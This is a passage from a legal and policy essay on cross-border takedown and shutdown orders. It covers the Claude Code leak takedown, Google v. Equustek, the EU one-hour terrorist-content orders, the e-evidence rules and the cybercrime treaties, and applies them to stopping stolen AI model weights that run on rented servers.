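### The Claude Code notices

Copyright notices can also go wrong on a large scale, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 31 March it published a new version of its programming tool, Claude Code, with a file that exposed its source code. Trend Micro traces this to a packaging error. The leak included the program that connects Claude to a user's computer but not Claude's weights. Within hours people had copied the code to thousands of places on GitHub.

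Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Some were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer lost a fork that contained none of the leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the breadth of the takedown was an accident. TechDefused reports that the repository named in the notice belonged to a much larger network of forks, and that GitHub acted against the whole network, as it had with LLaMA.

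Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. These were about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, so the takedown had affected many people who had done nothing wrong. It also missed some people who were deliberately keeping the leaked code, which stayed available. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a personal blog, notes that people had archived the code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to notices.

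The same thing could happen with a model's weights. Public sites host thousands of derivatives of open-weight models, often with similar names and overlapping files. A developer that asked a site to remove everything related to a leaked model could easily get lawful models removed too.

### Counter-notices and bonds

Someone who loses a page to a mistaken notice can send the host a counter-notice. The host must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, or risk liability to the user, unless the sender of the original notice goes to court. The user has to give a name and address, and a user outside the United States must accept the authority of an American court. These requirements would probably deter a thief, but they might also deter a researcher in Brazil who had every right to the file.

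Two weeks is also a long time for a business that depends on the missing files. American law makes the sender of a false notice pay damages only if the sender knew it was false, so an accident like Anthropic's probably would not qualify. The people affected by that accident got their repositories back quickly because Anthropic admitted the mistake.

Court orders have a stronger safeguard, at least in principle. The applicant normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In Microsoft's cybercrime cases, the bonds have ranged from $50,000 to $250,000. Lubin and Marinotti find these sums absurdly low. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say they are enough when only criminals use the infrastructure, and that a defendant who disagrees can ask the judge to raise them.

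That defence works only if the applicant has identified the infrastructure correctly. The bond also covers only the parties to the case, so a No-IP customer who lost access to a home computer could not have claimed on it. An order to switch off a rented server that held a stolen model might disconnect other customers of the same host, who could not claim on the bond either. A judge could reduce the risk by letting the host object and basing the bond on how many people might lose service.

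## Court orders with worldwide effect

Microsoft's court orders mostly applied to web addresses and servers in the United States. Some judges have gone further and ordered companies to change what they do in every country. In the leading case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), seven of nine judges upheld an order that Google remove a group of websites from its search results worldwide. A similar order could require a cloud provider to shut down every copy of a stolen model on its machines, in any country.

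### How Equustek got an order against Google

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. In 2011 it sued a distributor, Datalink, which it accused of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location.

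Equustek then turned to Google. In December 2012 a judge forbade Datalink to do business through any website, and Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca's search results. But Datalink moved its products to new pages. Most of its buyers lived outside Canada, and Canadians could still find the sites through other versions of Google. In June 2014 Justice Fenlon, a trial judge in Vancouver, gave Google 14 days to remove the sites from its search results worldwide until the case ended.

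Google objected that it was not a party to the lawsuit. Justice Abella, writing for the majority, answered that courts already bind outsiders whose services help a wrongdoer, even innocently. They order banks to freeze a defendant's money and internet providers to reveal who is behind an anonymous fraud. Fenlon had given the example of a warehouse that ships goods for a manufacturer. A judge could order it to stop shipping, although customers abroad would then go without their goods. A cloud provider that rents machines to a thief resembles the warehouse more closely than Google does, because the stolen model is on its premises.

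Google also argued that a worldwide order violated comity, the restraint and respect that courts show towards the laws and judgments of other states. Abella called this argument theoretical because Google had named no law that it would break by complying. If Google found one, it could ask the Vancouver court to change the order. She would not make Equustek prove, country by country, that the order was lawful.

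### Power over a company and power over its servers

A court has personal jurisdiction over a company, meaning the power to make orders against it, when the company has enough connection with the place where the court sits. Google sold advertising and ran searches in British Columbia, and it accepted that this was enough. Abella held that a court with this power can control the company's conduct "anywhere in the world" when necessary to make the order effective.

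The court still cannot send officers into a data centre abroad, so the judge orders the company to have its own staff do the work. If the company refuses, the court can punish it for contempt, for example by fining it and collecting the fine from its Canadian assets. Abella wrote that Google had to act only where it controlled its search engine, so the location of each server hardly mattered.

The method works only if the company would lose something by disobeying. The Vancouver court had power over Datalink too, but Datalink had left and disobeyed. A bulletproof host such as Virtualine would probably disobey too.

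### The two dissenting judges

Justices Côté and Rowe agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have done so. The order was supposed to last only until the trial, but it gave Equustek so much that the company had little reason to finish the case. The trial court had already amended it at least seven times as Datalink opened new sites. Customers could also reach those sites through other search engines, links or email. The dissenters wanted Equustek to try other remedies, such as going to court in France, where Datalink had assets, or seeking orders against internet service providers.

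They also thought Google had not helped Datalink break the law. Datalink disobeyed the 2012 order as soon as it opened a website, whether or not anyone could find the site through Google. They wrote that if making a site easier to find counted as helping, supplying Datalink's electricity might count too.

Much of this would not apply to a cloud provider. Switching off a rented machine stops the copy on it, whereas removing a search result leaves the website running. The order would still need constant amendments, because a thief can rent new machines as easily as Datalink opened new sites. The worry that an interim order settles the case would be greater if the judge ordered the provider to delete the model, since a later ruling for the customer could not bring the file back.

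### California's refusal and Vancouver's reply

Google sued Equustek in California less than a month after losing in Canada, and Equustek did not defend the case. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. He relied on Section 230, an American statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Removing material is something publishers do, so punishing Google for failing to remove information that Datalink had provided would treat Google as its publisher. Davila did not decide whether the order also violated freedom of speech or comity.

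Google took this ruling back to Vancouver and asked the court to cancel or change its order. Justice Smith of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused in April 2018, in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack*. He reasoned that no American law prohibited Google from removing the sites, so it could obey the Canadian order without breaking the law at home. The position would have been different if, say, Datalink had obtained an American order requiring Google to list them. The California ruling meant only that nobody could enforce the Canadian order in American courts.

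In *Google attempted end run around Canadian courts fails*, Sookman (2018) welcomed the decision as confirming Canadian courts' power over parties within their jurisdiction. He had represented music and publishing groups that intervened in the Supreme Court case.

Smith's distinction between being free to refuse and being forbidden to comply seems sound, and it explains how both rulings could stand. Google had already removed the sites worldwide and still had a Canadian business to protect. The effect of the removal is less clear. Datalink kept opening new sites, which Smith took as a sign that the order was working, but this also shows that Datalink was still trading. He left the evidence on sales to the trial judge.

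An American cloud provider might invoke Section 230 to resist a foreign order to shut down a stolen model. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so it would be a poor defence to a copyright claim, if weights can be copyrighted at all. It might work better against a trade secret claim, because Congress said in 2016 that the new federal trade secrets law does not count as intellectual property law for such purposes. But if the thief runs the model privately, switching off his machine would be hard to describe as removing published material.

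### Australia's refusal

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses. The commissioner said this wasn't enough, because many Australians use virtual private networks, which make them appear to be in another country. She wanted X to hide the posts from everyone.

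In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary injunction on 22 April, when X's lawyer had only just received the papers. After hearing full argument, he refused to extend it. He accepted that the law aimed to keep the video from everyone physically in Australia, that only worldwide removal would achieve this, and that X could remove the posts without breaking American law. But he doubted that it was "reasonable" to require a step that would determine what people with no connection to Australia could see.

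The Canadian and Australian judges described the same sort of order in opposite ways. Abella saw an instruction to one company at the place where it controlled its service, while Kennett saw Australian law governing X in the United States and in every country where it had servers. Abella also applied a judge's broad discretion to grant injunctions, whereas Kennett was interpreting a statute, and courts presume that a legislature does not intend to regulate matters that belong to other states.

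Kennett also raised a practical concern. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the injunction, and he thought other countries would probably ignore or disparage the notice. Abella was less troubled by such problems, perhaps because Google had a record of complying. Kennett's ruling was provisional, and the commissioner dropped the case on 5 June, before a final decision, according to the Federal Court of Australia's case file.

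*Global content orders* (Svantesson, 2024) calls the geographical reach of such an order "scope of jurisdiction", which is separate from whether the court has power over the company. Google and the dissenting judges in Canada accepted that the Vancouver court had power over Google, but disagreed with the majority about how the court should have used it.

### What European law leaves open

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on worldwide removal twice in autumn 2019. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing certain search results about individuals only from its European sites. The court held that EU law required removal across the EU but not beyond it. It said that a national authority could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

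The other case, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, concerned an Austrian politician whom a Facebook user had insulted. The court held that the EU's e-commerce directive did not stop an Austrian judge from ordering worldwide removal, provided the order respected international law. It left national courts to work out what international law allowed.

Under the ruling in the Austrian case, a court may also order a host to remove posts identical to the unlawful one, and posts with an equivalent meaning if the host can recognise them without making an independent assessment. With stolen weights, a host can find an exact copy by comparing files automatically, but recognising a derivative may take an expert. A judge who followed the same reasoning would have to specify how to identify a derivative, or limit the order to files that the developer had already identified.

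### Grok and Anna's Archive

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that on 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from generating nonconsensual sexual images of people living in the Netherlands. The court also banned material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. It ordered two X companies to stop offering Grok on the platform while the violations continued. Each defendant risked a penalty of €100,000 a day.

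Karlijn Han, a lawyer for the organisation that brought the case, said Grok and X had to withdraw the undressing function "everywhere". The terms that Jahangir reports are narrower. The first ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, so it would plausibly cover a user in Brazil who uploaded a photograph of someone living in the Netherlands, but not of someone living in Brazil. Han may still be right in practice, because xAI may have to disable the function for everyone if it cannot determine where the person in a photograph lives, much as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from Americans because it could not identify foreigners.

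X Corp, the American company, does not offer services directly in the Netherlands, and the court found that it had no jurisdiction over harm outside the country from images of fictitious people. It therefore applied only the ban on undressing real people to X Corp, while X's European company had to comply with both bans. A claimant seeking to stop a stolen model would have to check which company in a cloud group controls the machines and whether the court has jurisdiction over that company.

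The case also shows why a court might want independent evidence that a company has complied. On 9 March the defendants flatly denied that Grok could still produce such images, but on the same day the claimants used it to make a sexualised video of a real person from one photograph. The court gave this considerable weight. It required xAI to explain in writing how it had complied, but that explanation still comes from the company itself.

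In another 2026 case, a New York court entered a default judgment ordering intermediaries worldwide to disable Anna's Archive, a site that helps people find and download pirated books. The defendants did not appear, so nobody argued against the order's breadth. Under American procedure, an injunction binds the defendants, their agents, and others who know of the order and actively work with them. A foreign company that merely manages a web address could dispute that it belongs to any of these groups, or ignore the order if it has no business in the United States. In January, the site had lost its .org address, which an American organisation manages, but it carried on at addresses managed in other countries. The order's worldwide wording gives the court no extra power over those foreign managers.

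### Asking a foreign court to enforce an injunction

If a company refuses to obey, the claimant may have to ask a court in the country where the servers are to recognise the order, that is, give it legal effect there. Courts do this much more readily for money judgments, because enforcement ends once officials have seized property worth a fixed sum. With an injunction, the foreign judge has to interpret another court's instructions, monitor whether the defendant follows them and punish disobedience. The original court may also change the order later, as the Vancouver court was free to do.

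Courts in the English tradition long enforced foreign judgments only if they were final and for a definite sum of money. The Supreme Court of Canada relaxed this rule in 2006 in *Pro Swing v. Elta Golf*, which concerned an Ohio court's orders about golf clubs sold under a disputed trademark. It accepted that Canadian courts could enforce foreign orders other than money judgments, but a majority refused to enforce the Ohio orders. The court was therefore quite cautious about enforcing foreign orders, though it later upheld a worldwide injunction issued in Canada.

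Most American states have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments but let judges decide whether to enforce foreign injunctions as a matter of comity. A 2019 Hague convention obliges its members to recognise many civil judgments, including some that order conduct. But it excludes interim measures and intellectual property, so it would do little to help enforce an urgent order to shut down a stolen model. EU countries generally enforce one another's injunctions, including some interim ones if the defendant had a chance to be heard.

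A daily penalty can partly solve the problem because it turns disobedience into a debt. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that American courts could recognise one such penalty, imposed by a French court over copied photographs of Picasso's works, as a money judgment. The claimants in the Grok case might therefore be able to collect money in places where they could not enforce the ban.

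### Laws that forbid compliance

Smith's reasoning in Vancouver depended on Google being free to comply. A company may not be free to do so in a country with a blocking statute, which forbids people or companies to comply with certain foreign orders without permission.

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to perform acts reserved for public officials on Swiss soil for a foreign state without authorisation. Swiss law treats much evidence-gathering for foreign courts as official work. In 2021 the country's highest court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had handed client files to the US Justice Department. Someone who copied a disk in Zurich for a Canadian judge could therefore be at risk of prosecution. A cloud provider that suspended a customer for breaking its terms would be safer, since companies routinely do that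 without the state's help.

China has several such rules. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. The article would apply to handing over a suspect model file or the records of who had rented the machine, but its wording does not forbid switching the machine off.

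Article 4 of China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance is wider in one respect, because it forbids people and organisations in China to give foreign states evidence or any other assistance the law covers, unless the authorities consent. That assistance includes seizing and freezing property, so disabling a server for a foreign criminal case might qualify. The article does not apply to private lawsuits, so the host could face less legal risk in complying with a civil claim by the developer than with a request from foreign prosecutors.

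Under rules from 2021, China's commerce ministry can also forbid compliance with foreign measures that China considers unjustified. A Chinese company can then sue anyone whose compliance caused it a loss. The rules mainly target sanctions that restrict dealings with third countries, so an ordinary court order over stolen files may fall outside them.

The EU also has a blocking statute, but it bans compliance only with listed American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that the ban could apply even though no American authority had told the company to act. European law had the opposite effect in the Nayara case, where it was Microsoft's reason for cutting off the customer.

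A blocking statute does not automatically defeat a worldwide order. American judges often weigh such a law against the need for evidence and order the company to produce the evidence anyway. In Canada, the company could use the statute to ask the court to change the order, because Abella invited Google to return if it could show that complying would break another country's law.

### A cloud provider with servers in three countries

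Suppose a Canadian developer finds stolen copies of its model on machines in Canada, the United States and Switzerland. One American cloud provider, with offices in Vancouver, owns all the machines. The developer asks a Vancouver judge to order the provider to stop all three copies, preserve the disks and name the customer.

Supporters of worldwide orders would say that a narrower order is useless because the thief can run the model equally well from any of the three countries. Stopping only the Canadian copy would warn him and leave him able to use the others. Separate lawsuits would take longer and might give him time to move the file, whereas the provider's staff could probably suspend all three machines from one office. Breaking into a computer to steal a file is a crime in all three countries, so it is hard to argue that Canada is imposing its own values on the others.

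Opponents would reply that the Vancouver judge is deciding what may run in Zurich without hearing from the Swiss customer. The customer may have bought the file in good faith, or the developer may have mistaken a lawful model for its own. Other courts could claim the same power. A German judge who followed the Munich ruling on song lyrics could order the provider to delete a model everywhere, including in England, where the High Court took a different view of what a model contains. A government could demand the worldwide removal of a model because it answers questions about a massacre. Kennett noted widespread alarm that various regimes might use such a power, and not always for good purposes.

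The case for a worldwide order is stronger here than it was in the Australian dispute. Blocking the bishop's video in Australia kept most Australians from seeing it, even if some got round the block. But blocking Canadian users doesn't stop someone from using a private copy in Zurich to attack Canadian banks. This justifies a wide order when the claim is theft and the evidence is good, but not when countries disagree about whether the model is lawful.

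The judge could also limit the order by having the provider stop inference but keep the files, and by setting an early hearing at which the customer may object. The provider could suspend the American machine voluntarily even if an American court would not enforce the order. It could probably suspend the Swiss machine under its contract, but it should leave copying that machine's disk to the Swiss authorities, whom Canada would ask for mutual legal assistance.

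This depends on one company controlling all three machines and doing business in Canada. If the thief had rented the Swiss machine from a local firm with no Canadian office, customers or assets, the Vancouver court would probably have no jurisdiction over that firm. The developer would then need help from a Swiss court, or a treaty that let a foreign authority send the firm an order directly.

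## Orders sent directly to a provider in another country

If a Vancouver court cannot compel a Swiss hosting provider to act, Canadian prosecutors would ordinarily have to ask Switzerland for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to take investigative or coercive steps in the other's territory. Some newer laws let an authority send an order directly to the provider instead, and one EU law gives the provider only an hour to act.

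### Asking another government for help

A request for mutual legal assistance goes through several authorities. A Canadian investigator drafts it, describing the facts, the suspected crime and the help needed. The justice department in Ottawa checks it and sends it to its counterpart in Bern. Swiss officials then check it against the treaty and Swiss law, usually including whether the conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland. A Swiss prosecutor can then order the host to act or send in the police, and the customer may be able to appeal before any evidence leaves the country.

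A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2018, when it proposed a faster system, the European Commission also gave ten months as the usual time. Copying a one-terabyte weight file over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, so a thief who learned of such a request could move the model long before anyone acted on it.

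Unlike most of the faster routes, mutual legal assistance can end with police seizing the server, which would stop the model. But it is for criminal cases, so a developer suing a thief privately could not use it.

### Removal within an hour

The closest thing to a fast cross-border shutdown order is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which covers terrorist content online. Since June 2022, it has let an authority in any member state order a hosting company to remove such content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. Each member state chooses its own authority, which may be a court, a police force or a regulator. Companies based outside the EU must also comply if they offer their services there, and must appoint a legal representative in a member state.

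An authority that has never sent a company such an order must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency. The order gives reasons, the exact web address of the material, a time stamp and an electronic signature. The Commission keeps a public register of authorities, so a host can check that the sender is genuine. Such a check would help against the fake shutdown commands that Perez warned about. If an order contains an obvious error or too little information, the one-hour deadline starts only when the authority clarifies it.

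The authority must also send a copy to its counterpart in the host's home country. The home authority may review the order within 72 hours to decide whether it "seriously or manifestly" breaks the regulation or violates fundamental rights. If the host or the user who posted the material requests a review within 48 hours, the home authority must carry one out and decide within 72 hours of the request. If it finds a violation, the order lapses and the host must restore the material immediately. The material stays down in the meantime, so a lawful post could be offline for about five days even if everyone met their deadlines.

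Hosts and users can also challenge an order in court, but only in the country that issued it, so a Finnish user would have to sue in Spain over a Spanish order. The host must keep the removed material for six months, in case a court reverses the order or investigators need it. A company that persistently misses the one-hour deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### How authorities have used the one-hour order

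Spain issued the first two orders on 24 April 2023. One concerned a document on Telegram that glorified right-wing attacks, and the other an Islamic State video on the Internet Archive. Both items came down in under an hour, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Neither host had an office or legal representative in the EU at the time, so Spain had no home authority to send copies of the orders to, and the review meant to protect the hosts and their users did not take place.

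Six countries had issued at least 349 orders by the end of 2023. Germany sent 249 of them, mostly to Telegram, after Hamas attacked Israel that October. As far as the Commission knew, nobody had challenged any of the 349 orders. The orders may have been sound, or perhaps few people want to go to court in another country over a deleted post.

Orders have since become more common. Authorities issued more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, according to a November 2026 Commission evaluation cited in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*. As of April 2025, hosts had removed the material in 92% of cases, though this figure doesn't show how often they met the one-hour deadline. Between July 2023 and October 2026, authorities also sent hosts almost 190,000 referrals, which are requests for a company to check material against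 its own rules and remove it voluntarily.

Most removals therefore follow a request rather than an order. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) shows the same pattern in Germany, where the federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482 the year before, because hosts were increasingly removing material after a referral. Of the 245 orders, 203 went to companies outside Germany, and companies failed to carry out only about two (0.8%), according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Cloud providers would probably also comply with a well-documented request about a stolen model, since few would want to keep a customer who was running one.

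The review by the home authority has had some effect. In 2025 the German police examined 28 orders from other countries to German hosts, and the issuing authorities withdrew six of them after objections, according to Head Topics' *BKA nutzt Löschersuchen als bevorzugtes Mittel gegen Terrorinhalte online*. Six is a small number, though more than a fifth of the orders examined, and the article doesn't give the reasons. Officials would probably make more mistakes about model weights, because they can't judge them by reading or watching, as they can the material in these orders.

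Finding someone to receive the order can also be difficult. Member states told the Commission that they had trouble reaching companies outside the EU that had not appointed a representative. Meta has a European office but accepted orders only through a web form, which Spanish officials could not use to send the 12-hour notice or to copy the order to the home authority.

### Fast routes to evidence

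Other fast procedures cover cloud servers more fully, but investigators can use them only to obtain or preserve data. The EU's regulation on electronic evidence, Regulation 2023/1543, has applied since 18 August 2026. Under a production order, a provider in another member state must hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Under a preservation order, it must keep data for up to 60 days, which can be extended by 30, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. According to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*, every EU country except Denmark takes part, and a provider that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

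With these orders, a French judge could find out within hours who was renting a server in Ireland and could have the provider preserve the contents of the server's disk, but the model would keep running. The regulation applies to stored data and not to live interception, as the law firm A&L Goodbody points out, so the judge also could not use it to watch what the model was doing.

The system also started unevenly. In March 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to 22 countries that had not reported fully adopting a companion directive, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the regulation took effect.

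The American equivalent is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. A provider subject to American jurisdiction must now preserve or disclose data it controls, wherever the data is stored. American investigators with a warrant could therefore get the contents of a server Amazon runs in Frankfurt, including stolen model weights. The act also allows agreements with other governments, and the United States has made them with Britain and Australia. These let British and Australian authorities order data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases, and sometimes intercept communications as they happen.

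The act does not require a provider to switch off a customer's machine, but a provider that received a warrant about a stolen model might well suspend the customer under its own contract. Investigators who wanted to keep watching the thief would have to ask the provider not to suspend the account.

### What the cybercrime treaties allow

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime comes closer to a shutdown power. About 80 countries have joined it, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe. Article 19 requires each of them to let its authorities search computers on its territory, seize the data they find, and make data inaccessible or remove it from the machine. The official commentary gives computer viruses as an example of data that might call for the last two measures, and suggests encryption as one way to make data inaccessible. It adds that authorities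 should not destroy the data, so that they can return it if the case fails.

That would work well for a stolen weight file, but a model already loaded into memory could keep running after police encrypted the file on disk. To stop it, they would have to end the program or seize the machine, which Article 19 also allows. Under Article 31, one country can ask another to search for and secure data this way, but the request is still mutual legal assistance. The convention calls for a quick response when data might disappear but sets no deadline in hours or days.

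Article 35 also requires each member to keep a contact point open day and night. The contacts give technical advice, have data preserved, and help collect evidence and locate suspects. An investigator in Ottawa could use the network to have a disk in Zurich preserved overnight. The contacts' tasks don't include disabling the model, although a good contact would know which prosecutor to call.

A Second Protocol to the convention, opened for signature in May 2022, would speed things up further by letting investigators ask foreign companies directly for the names behind accounts and web addresses. It would also require officials to handle emergency requests for mutual assistance at any hour, which is the part most relevant to a shutdown. A request counts as an emergency only when someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk, so a model being used to attack a hospital might qualify,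 but one being used to rob banks probably would not. By the middle of 2025, the protocol still lacked the five ratifications it needed to take effect.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually include countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention, such as China and Russia. More than 60 governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it takes effect only after 40 have ratified it, and far fewer had done so by the end of the year. Its rules on making data inaccessible and on round-the-clock contacts are similar to those in the Budapest Convention. Countries that joined would still carry out these measures on their own territory, at one another's request.

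### Adapting the one-hour order to AI copies

If someone put stolen weights on a public download page, a law like the one on terrorist content could work with few changes. The page has an address, and the host could remove the file within an hour. Such a law would be much harder to apply to someone who runs the model privately on a rented server. The terrorist content regulation covers companies that store material and make it available to the public at a user's direct request. Its preamble excludes cloud infrastructure that benefits the user only indirectly. Lawmakers would have to extend the rules to cloud providers and private use.

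The order's requirements would also have to change. X says in its *TERREG Report 2025* that it complies with removal orders by withholding the posts within the EU. Blocking European visitors would not stop a private copy, so the order would have to require the provider to stop inference on a particular machine, even one outside the EU. That would again raise the objections to worldwide court orders.

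EU countries also share a definition of terrorist offences, which the regulation relies on. They have no equivalent for stolen models. A 2013 EU directive requires countries to punish people who break into computers, but it doesn't cover someone who later receives the stolen files. Germany has made it a crime to acquire stolen data in order to profit or to harm someone. A shared law would have to define when holding a stolen model is illegal and specify what happens to someone who bought it in good faith.

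Even with a shared definition, the facts would be harder to establish than they are for a propaganda video, which a police officer can assess by watching it. Whether a weight file was stolen depends on where it came from and whether its holder had permission, and inspecting the file doesn't reveal either. It would be sensible to limit the fast procedure to thefts that the developer has reported to the police, with a signed statement that the holder has no licence. Disputes like the Munich case over song lyrics should stay with ordinary courts.

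A shared prohibition also needs someone to enforce it. The EU's ban on AI systems that make nude images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. On the first day, nine of the ten most visited sites were still online, according to an analysis cited in a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). The party, which is in opposition and has reason to dwell on a slow start, also complained that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban. The terrorist content regulation had the same problem. In January 2023, more than seven months after it took effect, the Commission opened proceedings against 22 countries that had failed to name an authority. These gaps matter because a thief needs only one country with no authority in place to receive the order.

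### Which machine to switch off

A removal order gives an exact web address, but a program running inside a rented server may not have one. Investigators might know only the network address an attack came from. Several customers can share such an address, and a host may reassign it within hours, so the order would also need the exact time of the attack. With both, the host could usually identify the customer and the virtual machine. Investigators could also use an electronic evidence order to ask which other machines the customer rented, so that they could stop all of them at once.

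The host usually has to switch off the whole machine rather than a single program, because the customer controls the software and may have encrypted the disk. If the thief had broken into an innocent company's rented server to run the model, the order would also take that company's services offline. The host should therefore save the disk before switching off the machine, and the authority should have to say whether it has checked for other users.

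The terrorist content regulation rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. Requiring hosts to search every customer's rented servers for files on a list of stolen ones would be more intrusive than a search of public posts, and it would miss encrypted files and altered copies.

### Who could check the evidence

Suppose Germany orders an Irish provider to stop a machine running a suspected copy of a developer's model, and the Irish authority has 72 hours to review the order. The Irish officials would need to know whether the file on the machine is a copy. A direct comparison requires both that file and the original weights. The developer would be reluctant to send its most valuable secret to a foreign police force, particularly after a theft. A laboratory trusted by both governments could make the comparison and send the Irish authority a report.

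The present standard of review would also be too weak. An official can spot a "manifest" mistake in an order against a newspaper article, but a mistaken technical report might look convincing. It would be safer to make the order expire after 72 hours unless the home authority confirmed the match. This would put the burden of proof on the government that wanted the model stopped, so a customer whose lawful model had been shut down would get it back without having to prove anything. If confirming the match took longer, a judge could extend the order.

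The European Commission (2026) wrote in February that it would consider revising the terrorist content regulation after the evaluation. A revision could include such changes, but a separate law for stolen models would probably be better, because the regulation's rules on public speech have little to do with a private program on a rented machine.

### Objections to removal within an hour

Civil-liberties groups opposed the one-hour rule from the start. One of their main complaints is that a police officer can have material removed throughout the EU before any judge has seen it. France's Constitutional Council accepted much of this argument in June 2020, when it struck down a law with a similar deadline for terrorist and child abuse material. The Council objected that the authorities alone decided what was illegal, and that an hour gave the host no time to get a judge's ruling before it had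 to obey.

Supporters reply that courts can quickly correct mistakes afterwards, and the same council accepted a version of this argument two years later. In August 2022 it upheld the French law implementing the EU regulation. Under that law, a host or user can go to an administrative court within 48 hours, and the court must rule within 72 hours. The host still had only an hour to comply, so the prospect of a quick ruling seems to have mattered a great deal. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has since suggested external oversight when authorities issue orders. A judge on call could provide that for stolen models, since such orders would presumably be rare.

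Critics also expect hosts to remove too much because hosts, like Microsoft in the Nayara case, risk a penalty if they do too little. Authorities can also make large mistakes. In 2019, before the regulation existed, the Internet Archive reported that it had received more than 550 mistaken notices from French police, some aimed at whole collections of books and scholarly papers. It could ignore those notices because they were only requests. Under the regulation, authorities must consider a company's size and whether it was at fault before they fine it, and small hosts can plead that they were technically unable to comply. These rules help hosts that have been slow, but they give hosts little reason to question a doubtful order.

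A cloud provider has somewhat more reason to be careful, since it may lose a paying customer. But that customer may pay a few hundred dollars a month, far less than 4% of the provider's turnover. Governments could promise to compensate customers for mistaken shutdowns, which would also make the issuing authority more careful.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well the safeguards work. EDRi (2024), a network of digital-rights organisations, complained that the Commission's first report on the regulation came more than eight months late. The Commission said that governments and companies had supplied information late, and that it had also wanted to cover the first months of Europol's new system for sending orders. Only 18 of the 27 member states had supplied information by the end of 2023.

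Secrecy makes this worse, because an authority can forbid a host to tell the user about a removal for six weeks and can extend the ban for another six. Police have good reason to do this when they are preparing arrests. With a stolen model, they might want secrecy until they had stopped every copy they knew about. After that, secrecy would achieve little, because the customer would notice at once that the machine was off. An innocent customer would also need to know why in order to object.

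## Removing malicious software across borders

The EU's one-hour order goes to the company that hosts the material. Police and security firms have sometimes acted more directly, removing malicious software from thousands of computers in several countries. Most of these operations targeted botnets, networks of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely.

Infected machines typically contact a control server at regular intervals for instructions. Investigators who take over that server's address can direct the machines to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole cuts the criminals off from the machines and lets investigators count them and see roughly where they are. Investigators can sometimes also use it to send the malware a command to delete itself.

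### Conficker and the volunteers

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, the infected machines all generated the same new list of 250 web addresses and tried to reach them for instructions, so the worm's author could take control by registering any one of them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list and began registering the addresses first.

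The people working to contain the Conficker worm had no legal power to make anyone help. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 participants, describes how they got voluntary help. In January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that runs addresses ending in .biz, to block those the worm would try to contact. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. The waiver mattered because the security company FireEye had tried the same method against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, and could not afford to continue after about two weeks.

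The early versions of Conficker used only eight address endings, including China's .cn. The volunteers worried that they might not get China's help, but the Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a public holiday.

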